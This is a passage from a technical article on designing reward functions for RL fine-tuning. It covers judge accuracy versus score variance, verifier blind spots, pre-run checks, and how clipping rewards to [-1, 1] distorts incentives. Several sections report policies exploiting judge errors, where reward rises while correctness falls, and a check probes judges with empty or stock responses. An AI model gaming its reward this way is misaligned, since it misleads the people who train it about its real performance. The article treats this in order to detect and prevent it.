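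| Judge | Accuracy | J | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

Half of the test responses are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. If the errors were random, a J of 0.62 would slow learning without reversing it. Either the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, or Qwen3-1.7B judged the policy's responses less accurately than the test responses. The experiment used only one policy and four judges, none with an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so it does not establish the minimum accuracy a judge needs.

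Accuracy is also hard to interpret when right and wrong responses are unequal in number. Yan and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 responses on which strong models disagreed, and 709 of these are wrong. A judge that rejected every response would score 70.9% but teach the policy nothing. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Qwen2.5-72B only 62.4%, but we would need their false-positive and false-negative rates to tell how well each separates right responses from wrong ones.

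The kind of error a reward function makes matters too. The rule-based checker math-verify scored 67.0% on the easier test, with 85.6% on numbers but 51.6% on text. *xVerify* (2025) introduced small models trained to check answers, which scored between 82.5% and 92.0% on the same test. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify as the reward beat training with math-verify by only 0.8 points, probably because most of a rule-based checker's errors are false negatives, which a policy can learn to avoid. In the xVerify experiments, policies learned to put their answers in the box that math-verify looks for, which left few wrong rejections for a more flexible checker to correct.

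Better verifiers have produced somewhat larger gains in other work. One system that Gupta and Joshi describe applies a rule and then a model. It added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Another ran a small model only on responses that a rule had rejected, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased time per step by 6%.

Giving the judge a reference answer is often the easiest way to improve it. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference answers, the scores of 11 of 12 judges fell by between 5.6 and 19 points. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 94.0% to 75.8%.

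### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy is usually the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which determ ​ines the update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly.

Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, and their intended rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Judge A scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Judge B scores them 1, 0 and 0.2, which puts the worst response above the middle one. If the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, a small training step changes that number in proportion to π(r - r̄), where r̄ is the average score. The average intended reward then rises at a rate proportional to

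$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)\big(r^*(x,y) - \bar r^*\big)$$

| Scores | Pairs in the right order | Variance of the scores | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 (intended reward) | 3 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 (judge A) | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.001 |
| 1, 0, 0.2 (judge B) | 2 of 3 | 0.187 | 0.044 |

Although judge B makes a ranking error, the policy initially improves 40 times as fast with it as with judge A. Both judges score the best response highest, so without a KL penalty either would eventually train the policy to give that response. With a penalty, the small gaps between judge A's scores also limit the final result. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under judge A gives the best response only 1.22 times as often as the worst, compared with 22,026 times under the intended reward.

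Multiplying judge A's scores by 50 would solve the problem by restoring the intended gaps. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The models still differ in which outputs they separate by large score gaps. For example, a reward model might score gibberish at -1 and every competent answer at about 0.5. If the policy writes only competent answers, most of the reward model's range never affects training.

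GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so judge A's scores would get the same advantages as the intended ones. But the division also enlarges errors by the same factor. If judge A's scores vary by 0.01 when it scores the same response twice, the advantages are largely noise. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

Their general result covers any model that writes one token at a time. It states that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

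$$\big(\text{average variance of the scores}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy's responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The proof shows that when the variance is small, the gradient is small and so are the higher derivatives of the objective, so the policy cannot quickly reach a region where the gradient is large. The limit applies to the intended reward as well as to the scored reward.

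They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward function can improve the policy quickly, as long as it gives a high score to one good response that the policy already produces fairly often. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every response, and neither assumption holds for language models.

### Testing variance against accuracy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by tuning Pythia-2.8B, using a high-quality reward model as the intended reward. They trained five other reward models on preference labels from that model, with different mixtures of responses from the policy and an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of the intended reward, which kept the order of responses but reduced the gaps between their scores. The table shows five of the seven reward functions.

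| Reward function | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Intended reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Intended reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

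After one pass through the prompts, the gain in intended reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward function's variance and -0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The policy improved much more slowly when tuned on the compressed reward than on less accurate ones. For roughly the first two passes, tuning on one of the trained reward models raised the intended reward faster than tuning on the intended reward itself. With longer training, the gains from trained reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

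The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as evidence against accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together. Only the two perfectly accurate functions break this pattern, and their low variance probably explains the negative sign. Razin and colleagues also note that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares, and that more accurate ones reached the same intended reward while moving less far from the reference model.

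### Why one model's best reward is another's worst

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward function. Suppose a weak model passes a programming task's strict test suite 1% of the time and its easy suite 50% of the time, while a strong model passes them 50% and 99% of the time. A right-or-wrong score with success rate p has a variance of p(1 - p), so the strict suite gives a variance of 0.01 for the weak model and 0.25 for the strong one. The easy suite gives about 0.25 for the weak model and 0.01 for the strong one. The weak model will learn faster from the easy suite, even though the strict suite is a better measure of correctness.

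Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies. No single reward model was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every policy. High variance makes a policy change quickly, and the reward this model assigned rose the most during training. The intended reward did not rise accordingly, because the model was inaccurate.

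### What reward benchmarks can predict

The benchmark in that experiment was *RewardBench* (2024), which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt and counts how often the reward model scores the better one higher. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared RewardBench scores with the results of tuning and found that, among the top reward models, higher scores tended to go with worse results.

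*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder version of the test and reports that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use. Its prompts were newly collected from people, not taken from the evaluations used for finished models. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six categories: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, each case has one good response and three bad ones.

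Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The change from one bad response per prompt to three could explain much of this drop by itself. A reward model that scores the good response above a single bad one 90% of the time would score it above all three 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

The two findings on correlation can both be true, because one covers only the top models, whose accuracies are close together. Among those models, differences in variance or in exploitable errors could matter more than small differences in accuracy. If so, a benchmark would be useful for rejecting poor reward models but much less useful for choosing among good ones. Gupta and Joshi report one such case, in which a checklist-based judge scored lower on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better policies.

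A benchmark also has to resemble the task. Yan and colleagues gave reward models right and wrong responses from their own test, without reference answers. A model that scored 93.3% on RewardBench picked the right response only 63.5% of the time, while a domain-specific model that scored 82.1% picked it 78.0% of the time.

### Accuracy on a changing policy

Even a well-matched test set contains responses from other models, or from the policy before training. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the source of a response matters by having 15 language models solve problems and then judge all the solutions without reference answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model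 had gotten wrong at least once.

Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, which a verifier can notice. A strong model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so its solution looks sound.

Ordinary accuracy can hide this decline. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model, and the weak model is correct 30% of the time and the strong one 80%. The verifier's accuracy rises from 76% on the weak model to 79% on the strong one because more of the strong model's solutions are correct. But J falls from 0.63 to 0.12, so much less of the learning signal remains.

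Zhou and colleagues compared two different models rather than following one through training. Still, tuning is meant to make a weak solver stronger, so its remaining mistakes may likewise become harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi regard this as a hypothesis for verifiers that have reference answers. They do cite a direct measurement for a less reliable kind of reward, which treats the policy's own most common answer as correct. In one such run, the rewards were right roughly 80% of the time at first but only 48% of the time some 260 steps later, even though the scored reward kept rising.

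Problem difficulty affects how often verifiers reject correct responses. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem and compare their solution with the response. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. The reward signal is therefore weakest on hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn.

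### Leaving out unreliable scores

The training program can exclude responses with less reliable scores from the update. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (ICML 2025) found that a reward model's highest and lowest scores are more reliable than the rest. It therefore filters responses by score before the PPO update, and reports improvements in mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

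If four responses score 0.9, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.1, and each score can be wrong by up to 0.1, the first response is certainly better than the last, but the middle two may be in the wrong order. Dropping the middle two loses little information and removes some noise. If every score is 0 or 1, there are no middle scores to drop. The method also doesn't protect against a response that exploits the reward model, because that response gets a high score and stays in the batch.

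### Checks before a tuning run

Most of these properties can be measured on a few thousand sampled responses. The following order puts the cheapest checks first.

1. Ask qualified people to do a sample of the task independently, with only the information that the model will get. OpenAI recommends revising the task if their answers differ. Otherwise the reward function will reward one expert's opinion and penalise another's.

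2. Sample about 16 responses to each of 200 training prompts from the starting model and score them all. Then score some of them a second time. If most groups tie, or if the gaps within a group are no larger than the change between two scorings, the policy will learn slowly or learn noise.

3. Check the starting success rate by hand. At a true rate of zero, an accurate verifier gives training nothing to reinforce, and an inaccurate one does harm: if it accepts 2% of wrong responses, every response it rewards is wrong. Even at a success rate of 1%, about two thirds of the rewarded responses would be wrong. A short run of failures doesn't prove that the rate is zero, since a model that succeeds 4% of the time has a 7% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Easier prompts, partial credit or supervised fine-tuning can provide the first successes.

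4. Calculate how much reward a guess earns. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. On yes-or-no questions, 40 of every 60 rewarded responses are lucky guesses, and training reinforces them as strongly as the sound ones. With ten equally likely answers, the figure is 8 of every 28. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a policy can also earn 70% of the reward without reading the question. OpenAI suggests dividing the classes into subclasses or asking for open-ended answers.

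5. Label 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses by hand, then convert the counts into error rates. Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of all responses, and the labels reveal 10 wrong responses among the accepted ones and 5 right ones among the rejected. Per 1,000 responses, that means 30 false positives among 695 wrong responses and 35 false negatives among 305 right ones. The rates are 4.3% and 11.5%, and J is 0.84. These are rough estimates, because 10 errors in 100 are compatible with a true share of anywhere from 5% to 18%.

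6. Try to fool the reward function. Submit empty responses, single symbols and stock openings with no answer after them. Gupta and Joshi report that such inputs raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B as a judge and to 14.6% for GPT-4o. Rephrase some high-scoring responses as well. In one study they describe, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers reworded its responses.

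7. Repeat the fifth check on responses from a stronger model, which may make the kind of mistakes that the policy will make later. If the reward function needs changes, keep separate cases for the final test. *Beyond Rubrics*, which improves the instructions given to judges, uses 500 cases from RewardBench 2 for development and 1,263 others for testing.

8. Make a short tuning run with each remaining candidate, using the model that the full run will tune. Every 20 steps or so, measure J on new responses and grade the policy with a trusted method that plays no part in training. Choose the reward function by the trusted grades, and stop the full run if J falls or those grades start to decline.

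## How clipping to [-1, 1] changes what is rewarded

A reward function can pass all of these checks and still train the wrong behaviour if the tuning service changes its scores before using them. Google's clipping doesn't change scores between -1 and 1, so it has no effect on many reward functions, but it makes others reward something their designers did not choose.

### Google's rule and the ranges elsewhere

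According to Google Cloud's reference, the service clips scores from four kinds of scorer: the customer's own Python function, a string match, a judge model whose reply the service converts to a number, and a scoring service that the customer hosts. In a string match, the customer chooses the scores for right and wrong answers, but the service still clips them. The reference doesn't list clipping for a judge model whose reply the service compares with an expected string, but it is safest to keep those scores within [-1, 1] too.

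A tuning job can use a single reward function, like the example in Google Cloud's *Quickstart*, which samples 16 responses per prompt. It can also combine several, in which case the service takes a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots}$$

The rule clips each scorer's output before the averaging, so every r in the formula lies between -1 and 1, and R does too if the weights are positive.

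Other services set different ranges. Fireworks AI's *Evaluators* specifies scores from 0 to 1, with 0.7 to 0.9 for a response that takes the right approach but has a minor error. The range for OpenAI's graders, which Microsoft also offers, depends on the type of grader. Trained reward models have no natural range. In *Reward Model reward value range*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user reports scores of 0.22 for a preferred response and -1.24 for a rejected one. A reply lists optional settings for clipping and normalising scores in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, though a forum reply is weak evidence for what the current version does.

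| Service or library | Scores |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Any number, then clipped to [-1, 1] |
| Fireworks AI | 0 to 1 |
| OpenAI's graders: string check | 0 or 1 |
| OpenAI's graders: judge model | A range that the customer sets |
| OpenAI's graders: Python code | Any number |
| TRL | Any number, with optional clipping and normalising |

A reward function written for Fireworks therefore works unchanged on Google's service, but a judge that scores from 1 to 7 does not, because clipping turns all its scores into 1.

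### Which reward functions clipping affects

Clipping can shrink some gaps between responses' scores more than others, or close a gap completely, but it never widens a gap or reverses the order of two responses. Either change can alter which policy has the highest average score, since only multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant to every score are certain to leave that unaffected.

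If a reward function returns only two different scores, clipping can only shrink or remove the gap between them. Scores of 5 and -5 become 1 and -1, and GRPO computes the same advantages from both pairs. Under PPO with a KL penalty, shrinking the gap from 10 to 2 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by five. Clipping removes the signal entirely only if both scores are at or beyond the same limit. For example, scores of 3 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one both become 1.

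Clipping needs more care when a reward function has three or more possible scores, and the most care when it is a trained reward model. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between a reward model's scores, so adding the same constant to all of them gives an equally valid model. The constant normally makes no difference to training, but it affects how much clipping shrinks those differences. Clipping the forum thread's scores of 0.22 and -1.24 gives 0.22 and -1, which reduces the gap from 1.46 to 1.22. If 0.5 is added first, the scores are 0.72 and -0.74, and clipping changes nothing. If 3 is added first, they are 3.22 and 1.76, and clipping turns both into 1.

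### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose a designer wants a model to answer only when it is fairly sure. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer -4, and an abstention, such as "I don't know", 0. If the model would be right with probability p, answering scores on average

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

which is better than 0 only when p is above 80%. Google's service raises the -4 to -1. The average becomes 2p - 1, and answering pays whenever p is above 50%.

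Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores -4 and abstaining scores 0. Clipping raises the score for a wrong answer to -1, so the model is rewarded for answering when its chance of being right is above 50%, instead of 80%. On 100 questions with a 60% chance each, answering all of them earns 60 - 160 = -100 by the designer's scores, so the model should abstain. After clipping, answering earns 60 - 40 = 20, so training favours answering despite the 40 wrong answers that the designer wanted to avoid.

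If a right answer scores a, a wrong one -b and abstaining 0, the threshold for answering is b/(a + b). This depends only on the ratio of a to b, so dividing all the scores by 4 brings them into the range and restores the 80% threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses scores that are always within the range, giving 1 - t for a right answer and -t for a wrong one, where t is the threshold.

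Changing the score for abstaining also moves the threshold. *TIAR* (2026) notes that scores of 1 for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fix the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are, so it varies the score for abstaining. If that score is A and the other two stay the same, the threshold is (1 + A)/2, so a score of 0.6 gives a threshold of 80%.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above |
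|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -4 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | -1 (clipped from -4) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | -1 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | -0.8 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | -1 | 0.6 | 80% |

The last row multiplies the original scores by 0.4 and adds 0.6. It uses the whole range, so the gaps between scores are as large as possible. Under GRPO, the three rescaled versions are equivalent. If the algorithm applies a KL penalty but doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, smaller gaps make the penalty relatively stronger. The tuning settings in Google's reference include a learning-rate multiplier but no β, so a customer can't lower the penalty to compensate, which makes the last row the best choice.

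The right threshold gives the model a reason to abstain at the right time, but the model also has to judge its own chances of answering correctly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adapt to whatever penalty it was given, but it responded only weakly to the penalty. At high penalties, models trained for one penalty each did better than applying a confidence cutoff from outside. This favours training on the penalty the designer wants, which clipping interferes with. If the prompt sets a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, clipping changes the reward used in the update from -4 to -1.

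A heavy penalty for wrong answers can also make the model stop answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse. Once all the responses in a group abstain, they all score 0, and GRPO learns nothing from a tied group. A model that is right 60% of the time but can't tell which answers are right scores higher under the 80% rule if it never answers. Clipping the penalty to -1 would prevent that collapse, but the model would then keep giving wrong answers.

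### Rubric scores above 1

Suppose a judge grades responses from 0 to 10, and three responses get 3, 6 and 9. Clipping to [-1, 1] turns all three scores into 1. Training then no longer favors the best response over the weakest, and if these are the only responses in the group, all the advantages are 0.

Adding a response that scores 0 brings back a signal, but a distorted one:

| Judge's score | Advantage without clipping | Clipped score | Advantage after clipping |
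|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1.34 | 0 | -1.73 |
| 3 | -0.45 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.58 |

With clipping, training reinforces the response that scored 3 as strongly as the one that scored 9, whereas without clipping it would make the response that scored 3 less likely. If the judge gives only whole numbers, the average clipped score is the share of responses that score above 0, so the reward trains the policy only to avoid complete failure.

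Dividing the judge's scores by 10 solves the problem, because 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give the same GRPO advantages as the original scores. It is easy to leave scores outside [-1, 1] by mistake. Google Cloud's example of extracting a score from a judge's reply produces 2.0, which the service would clip to 1 when converting it to a reward.

It can also be hard to notice, because a policy whose scores are nearly all 1 looks successful. A customer who hosts the scoring service can check for it by having the service return the unclipped score in a line of debugging text alongside the reward. The customer can read this text through Google's method for validating rewards and count how many scores fall outside the range. A low count before training isn't enough if the scale has no upper end, because training raises the scores and moves more of them above 1.

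### Importance belongs in the weight

A designer who cares three times as much about accuracy as about style might score an accurate response 3 for accuracy and a stylish one 1 for style, and give the two scorers equal weights. Clipping reduces the 3 to 1, so accuracy and style count equally. Giving accuracy a weight of 3 and keeping both scores at 1 preserves the priority:

| Response | Score of 3, before clipping | Score of 3, after clipping | Weight of 3 |
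|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but dull | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Stylish but wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Alibaba Cloud's tuning service also has a separate setting for each criterion's importance. An example in its *rl function development guide* weights accuracy at 0.6 and safety at 0.4.

The same mistake can let a model trade safety for other qualities. Suppose a response scores 1 each for accuracy and style if it has them, safety scores 0 for a safe response and -10 for an unsafe one, and all three scores have equal weight. The designer intends the -10 to rule out unsafe responses. Clipping changes it to -1, so an accurate, stylish, unsafe response averages (1 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0.33, which is higher than the 0 for a safe response that is neither accurate nor stylish. If the designer instead uses a safety score of -1 with a weight of 10, the unsafe response gets (1 + 1 - 10)/12 = -0.67, which is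 lower than the safe response's 0.

However, a weight cannot restore differences between one scorer's scores once clipping has removed them. If mild violations score -2 and severe ones -10, both are clipped to -1, and any weight multiplies them equally. To keep the difference, the designer has to rescale the scores to -0.2 and -1 before clipping, then apply the weight of 10 afterward.

Because the service divides by the sum of the weights, doubling every weight changes nothing, and adding a scorer reduces the effect of the others. With weights of 3 and 1, getting the facts right is worth 0.75. Adding a third scorer with a weight of 4 halves that to 0.375.

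Designers who add up the parts in their own Python function get no help from the weights, because the service clips the total. Suppose a function gives 1 for a right answer and a bonus of 0.2 for a short response:

| Response | Score | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1.2 | 1 |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Clipping removes the brevity bonus from right answers but not from wrong ones, so the bonus directly rewards only short wrong answers. Dividing every total by 1.2 keeps the bonus in both cases.

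Some prompts can also matter more than others. If a right answer scores 3 on critical prompts and 1 on routine ones, clipping makes the two scores equal. Scorer weights can't restore the difference because each one applies to every prompt. Rescaling the scores to 1 and 0.33 would preserve the difference under an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which removes the difference even without clipping, so the designer would have to include critical prompts more often.

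### Noise near the limit

Random noise in a score normally averages out over many responses. Near the limits of the range, clipping cuts off the errors on one side and keeps those on the other. Suppose a judge's score is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low:

| True score | Scores given | After clipping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 or 0.4 | 1.0 or 0.4 | 0.7 |
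| 0.9 | 1.2 or 0.6 | 1.0 or 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 or 0.7 | 1.0 or 0.7 | 0.85 |

Above 0.7, each extra 0.1 of true quality raises the average by only 0.05, so the policy gets half the incentive to turn a good response into an excellent one.

If the noise is the same for every response, the average scores stay in the correct order after clipping. The order can be wrong when some responses are harder to judge than others. For example, a response that the judge always scores 0.85 ranks above one whose true score is 0.9 but whose noisy scores average 0.8 after clipping. Clipping favours responses with consistent scores near the top of the range, but it favours those with inconsistent scores near the bottom. Scores of -1.2 and -0.6 average -0.9, but clipping raises their average to -0.8, which is higher than a steady -0.85.

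Averaging several independent judgments before returning the score reduces the problem. With two judgments of the response whose true score is 0.9, the function returns 1.2 a quarter of the time, 0.9 half of the time and 0.6 a quarter of the time. The average after clipping is then 0.85, compared with 0.8 with one judgment. Scaling the scores down also works. Multiplying every score by 0.75 turns 1.2 into 0.9, so the service no longer clips that response.

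### When clipping corrects an error

Leaving that spare room has a drawback, because clipping can also remove mistakes in the scores. In an earlier example, a reward function scored right responses 1 and wrong ones 0, but a bug gave a score of 2 to a bad response that the reference model gives one time in a million. At β = 0.05, the best policy gave that response 99.9% of the time. If the service clips the 2 to 1, the bad response scores the same as the right ones. The best policy then gives it about 0.0002% of the time, twice as often as the reference model does, and is right in nearly all other cases.

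The protection exists only because right responses already score the maximum. If the designer had halved all the scores to leave room above the right responses, those would score 0.5 and the bad one 1, and the best policy would give the bad response about 4% of the time. If the designer had also halved β, to keep the KL penalty equally strong relative to the scores, the best policy would again give the bad response 99.9% of the time. A designer who wants this protection should therefore set the scale so that the best legitimate response scores 1, and average judgments to reduce noise instead of leaving room above that score. Clipping also does not correct errors within the range, such as a checker giving an empty answer a score of 1.

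### Where the rule comes from

Clipping rewards to [-1, 1] became common with DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues (2015), which learned to play a range of Atari 2600 games. DQN predicts how much future reward each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The reward at each moment was the increase in the game's score.

Those increases vary widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, but eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600. Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings, including the step size for updates, in every game. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that clipping keeps the numbers the network has to predict small enough for one step size to work in all of them.

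A tuning service has a similar problem because its customers write reward functions on any scale, and this is a likely reason for Google's rule. Unlike DQN's designers, who would not adjust anything for individual games, a tuning customer can rescale the scores before the service clips them.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), explain what clipping did to the agent's goal. Without clipping, the agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards,

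$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count less. Game scores mostly change by whole numbers, so clipping turns every gain into 1 and every loss into -1. If a game has no losses, each term is 1 when the agent gains points and 0 when it does not. The sum is then a count of how often the agent scores, with later occasions counting less. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, state the condition explicitly: the agent maximises the frequency of rewards if none of them are negative. With losses, it maximises the number of gains minus the number of losses.

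In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 or more, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. Eating 20 pellets earns 500 points, while eating four pellets and a 1,600-point ghost in the same time earns 1,700. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1, so the totals become 20 and 5, ignoring the discount γ, and the agent prefers the pellets.

### What happened when Pop-Art replaced clipping

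Van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping so that the agent would learn from the original rewards, and normalised the network's prediction targets instead. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network to predict (Y - μ)/σ rather than the target Y. The agent multiplies each prediction by σ and adds μ before using it.

Every time μ and σ change, the same network output would translate into a different prediction. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights w and the constant b of the network's last layer:

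$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

If μ is 5, σ is 10 and the network outputs 2, its prediction is 25. If a run of large rewards then moves μ to 50 and σ to 100, the adjusted layer outputs -0.25, which still stands for 25. The method only shifts and scales the targets, so a ghost is still worth more than a pellet. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, the method also keeps every normalised target between -100 and 100, however large the reward.

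The researchers trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 games, once with clipping and once with Pop-Art. They evaluated each agent on the game's real score. The table gives the raw scores for six games, rescaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%.

| Game | With clipping | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 36% | 70% |
| Frostbite | 38% | 80% |
| Centipede | 33% | 473% |
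| Pong | 118% | 117% |
| Time Pilot | 287% | 78% |
| Star Gunner | 620% | -1% |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored nearly twice as high. Pong's rewards are already within [-1, 1], so clipping doesn't change them, and the two agents did equally well.

In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored higher than the Pop-Art agent, which was trained on the unclipped reward. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which is safer and earns more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that short-sightedness is part of the reason, because with γ at 0.99 the agents consider only about the next dozen seconds. Clipping distorted the reward,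 but in this game it happened to favour a better long-term strategy.

Over all 57 games, Pop-Art did better on 31, tied on one and did worse on 25. The median difference was 0.4 percentage points in its favour, and a few very large gains pulled the mean difference up to 34. Not all of these differences come from the change of goal, because the Pop-Art agents also trained without clipping the network's prediction errors and with differently scaled updates. In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent scored slightly below random play, so it had probably failed to learn the game rather than learned a different strategy. Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot are better evidence about the goal, because the agents' behaviour changed as expected from the rewards.

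Hessel and colleagues later trained the same algorithm with and without clipping, which isolates the effect better. A single agent had to learn all 57 games, and the table shows its median result on the human scale.

| Algorithm | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without Pop-Art, removing the clipping ruined training because of the size of the updates rather than the change in goal. With Pop-Art, the agent learned well with or without clipping, and maximising the frequency of rewards (clipped) gave about the same median score as maximising their sum (unclipped).

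That result depends a lot on the games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size suits the design of many Atari games. A player who keeps scoring is usually playing well. The same isn't true of a judge's grades, since a model that reliably gets 3 out of 10 is doing poorly.

Pop-Art has limits when rewards are very small, which matters to anyone who shrinks scores to fit a range. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art on Catch, a simple game, using A2C, which trains a critic, as PPO does. Each setting had 12 runs.

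| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art made training work when the rewards were a thousand times too large, but when they were a thousand times too small, training failed with or without it. Dividing a judge's grades by 10 is a far milder change, but the differences between scores may still be too small to learn from if a designer divides by the largest imaginable score instead of the largest that a good response could earn.

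## How clipping changes the size and stability of updates

Clipping also limits how much one score can change the model. If a bug or a scaling error produces a score of 50, training uses 1 instead. How much this helps depends on the algorithm, because the size of a score can affect the critic's predictions, the advantage, and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

### Large scores and the critic

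Because PPO's critic learns by reducing its squared error, a score r moves the critic's weights φ in proportion to

$$(r - V)\,\nabla_\phi V$$

If the critic predicts 0, a score of 50 moves its weights 50 times as far as a score of 1. When the scores and the critic's predictions all lie in [-1, 1], the error r - V stays between -2 and 2.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* shows that large scores affect the lower layers of the network even more. In a critic with only two weights, u in the lower layer and w in the top one, the prediction is V = wu and the update to u is proportional to (r - V)w. If all scores are 50 times larger, w has to grow about 50-fold to match them, and the errors are also about 50 times larger, so the update to u is about 2,500 (50²) times larger. Optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's update by a running measure of its recent size. This offsets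 much of the increase when scores are consistently large, but a sudden large score still causes a large update.

The same work measured the effect on Double DQN, which learns predictions in much the same way as a critic. For each of 57 Atari games, the researchers took the median gradient size during training. Without clipping, the medians ranged over more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games, so any single step size was far too large for some games and far too small for others. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude. Pop-Art, which normalises the prediction targets, reduced it to less than two.

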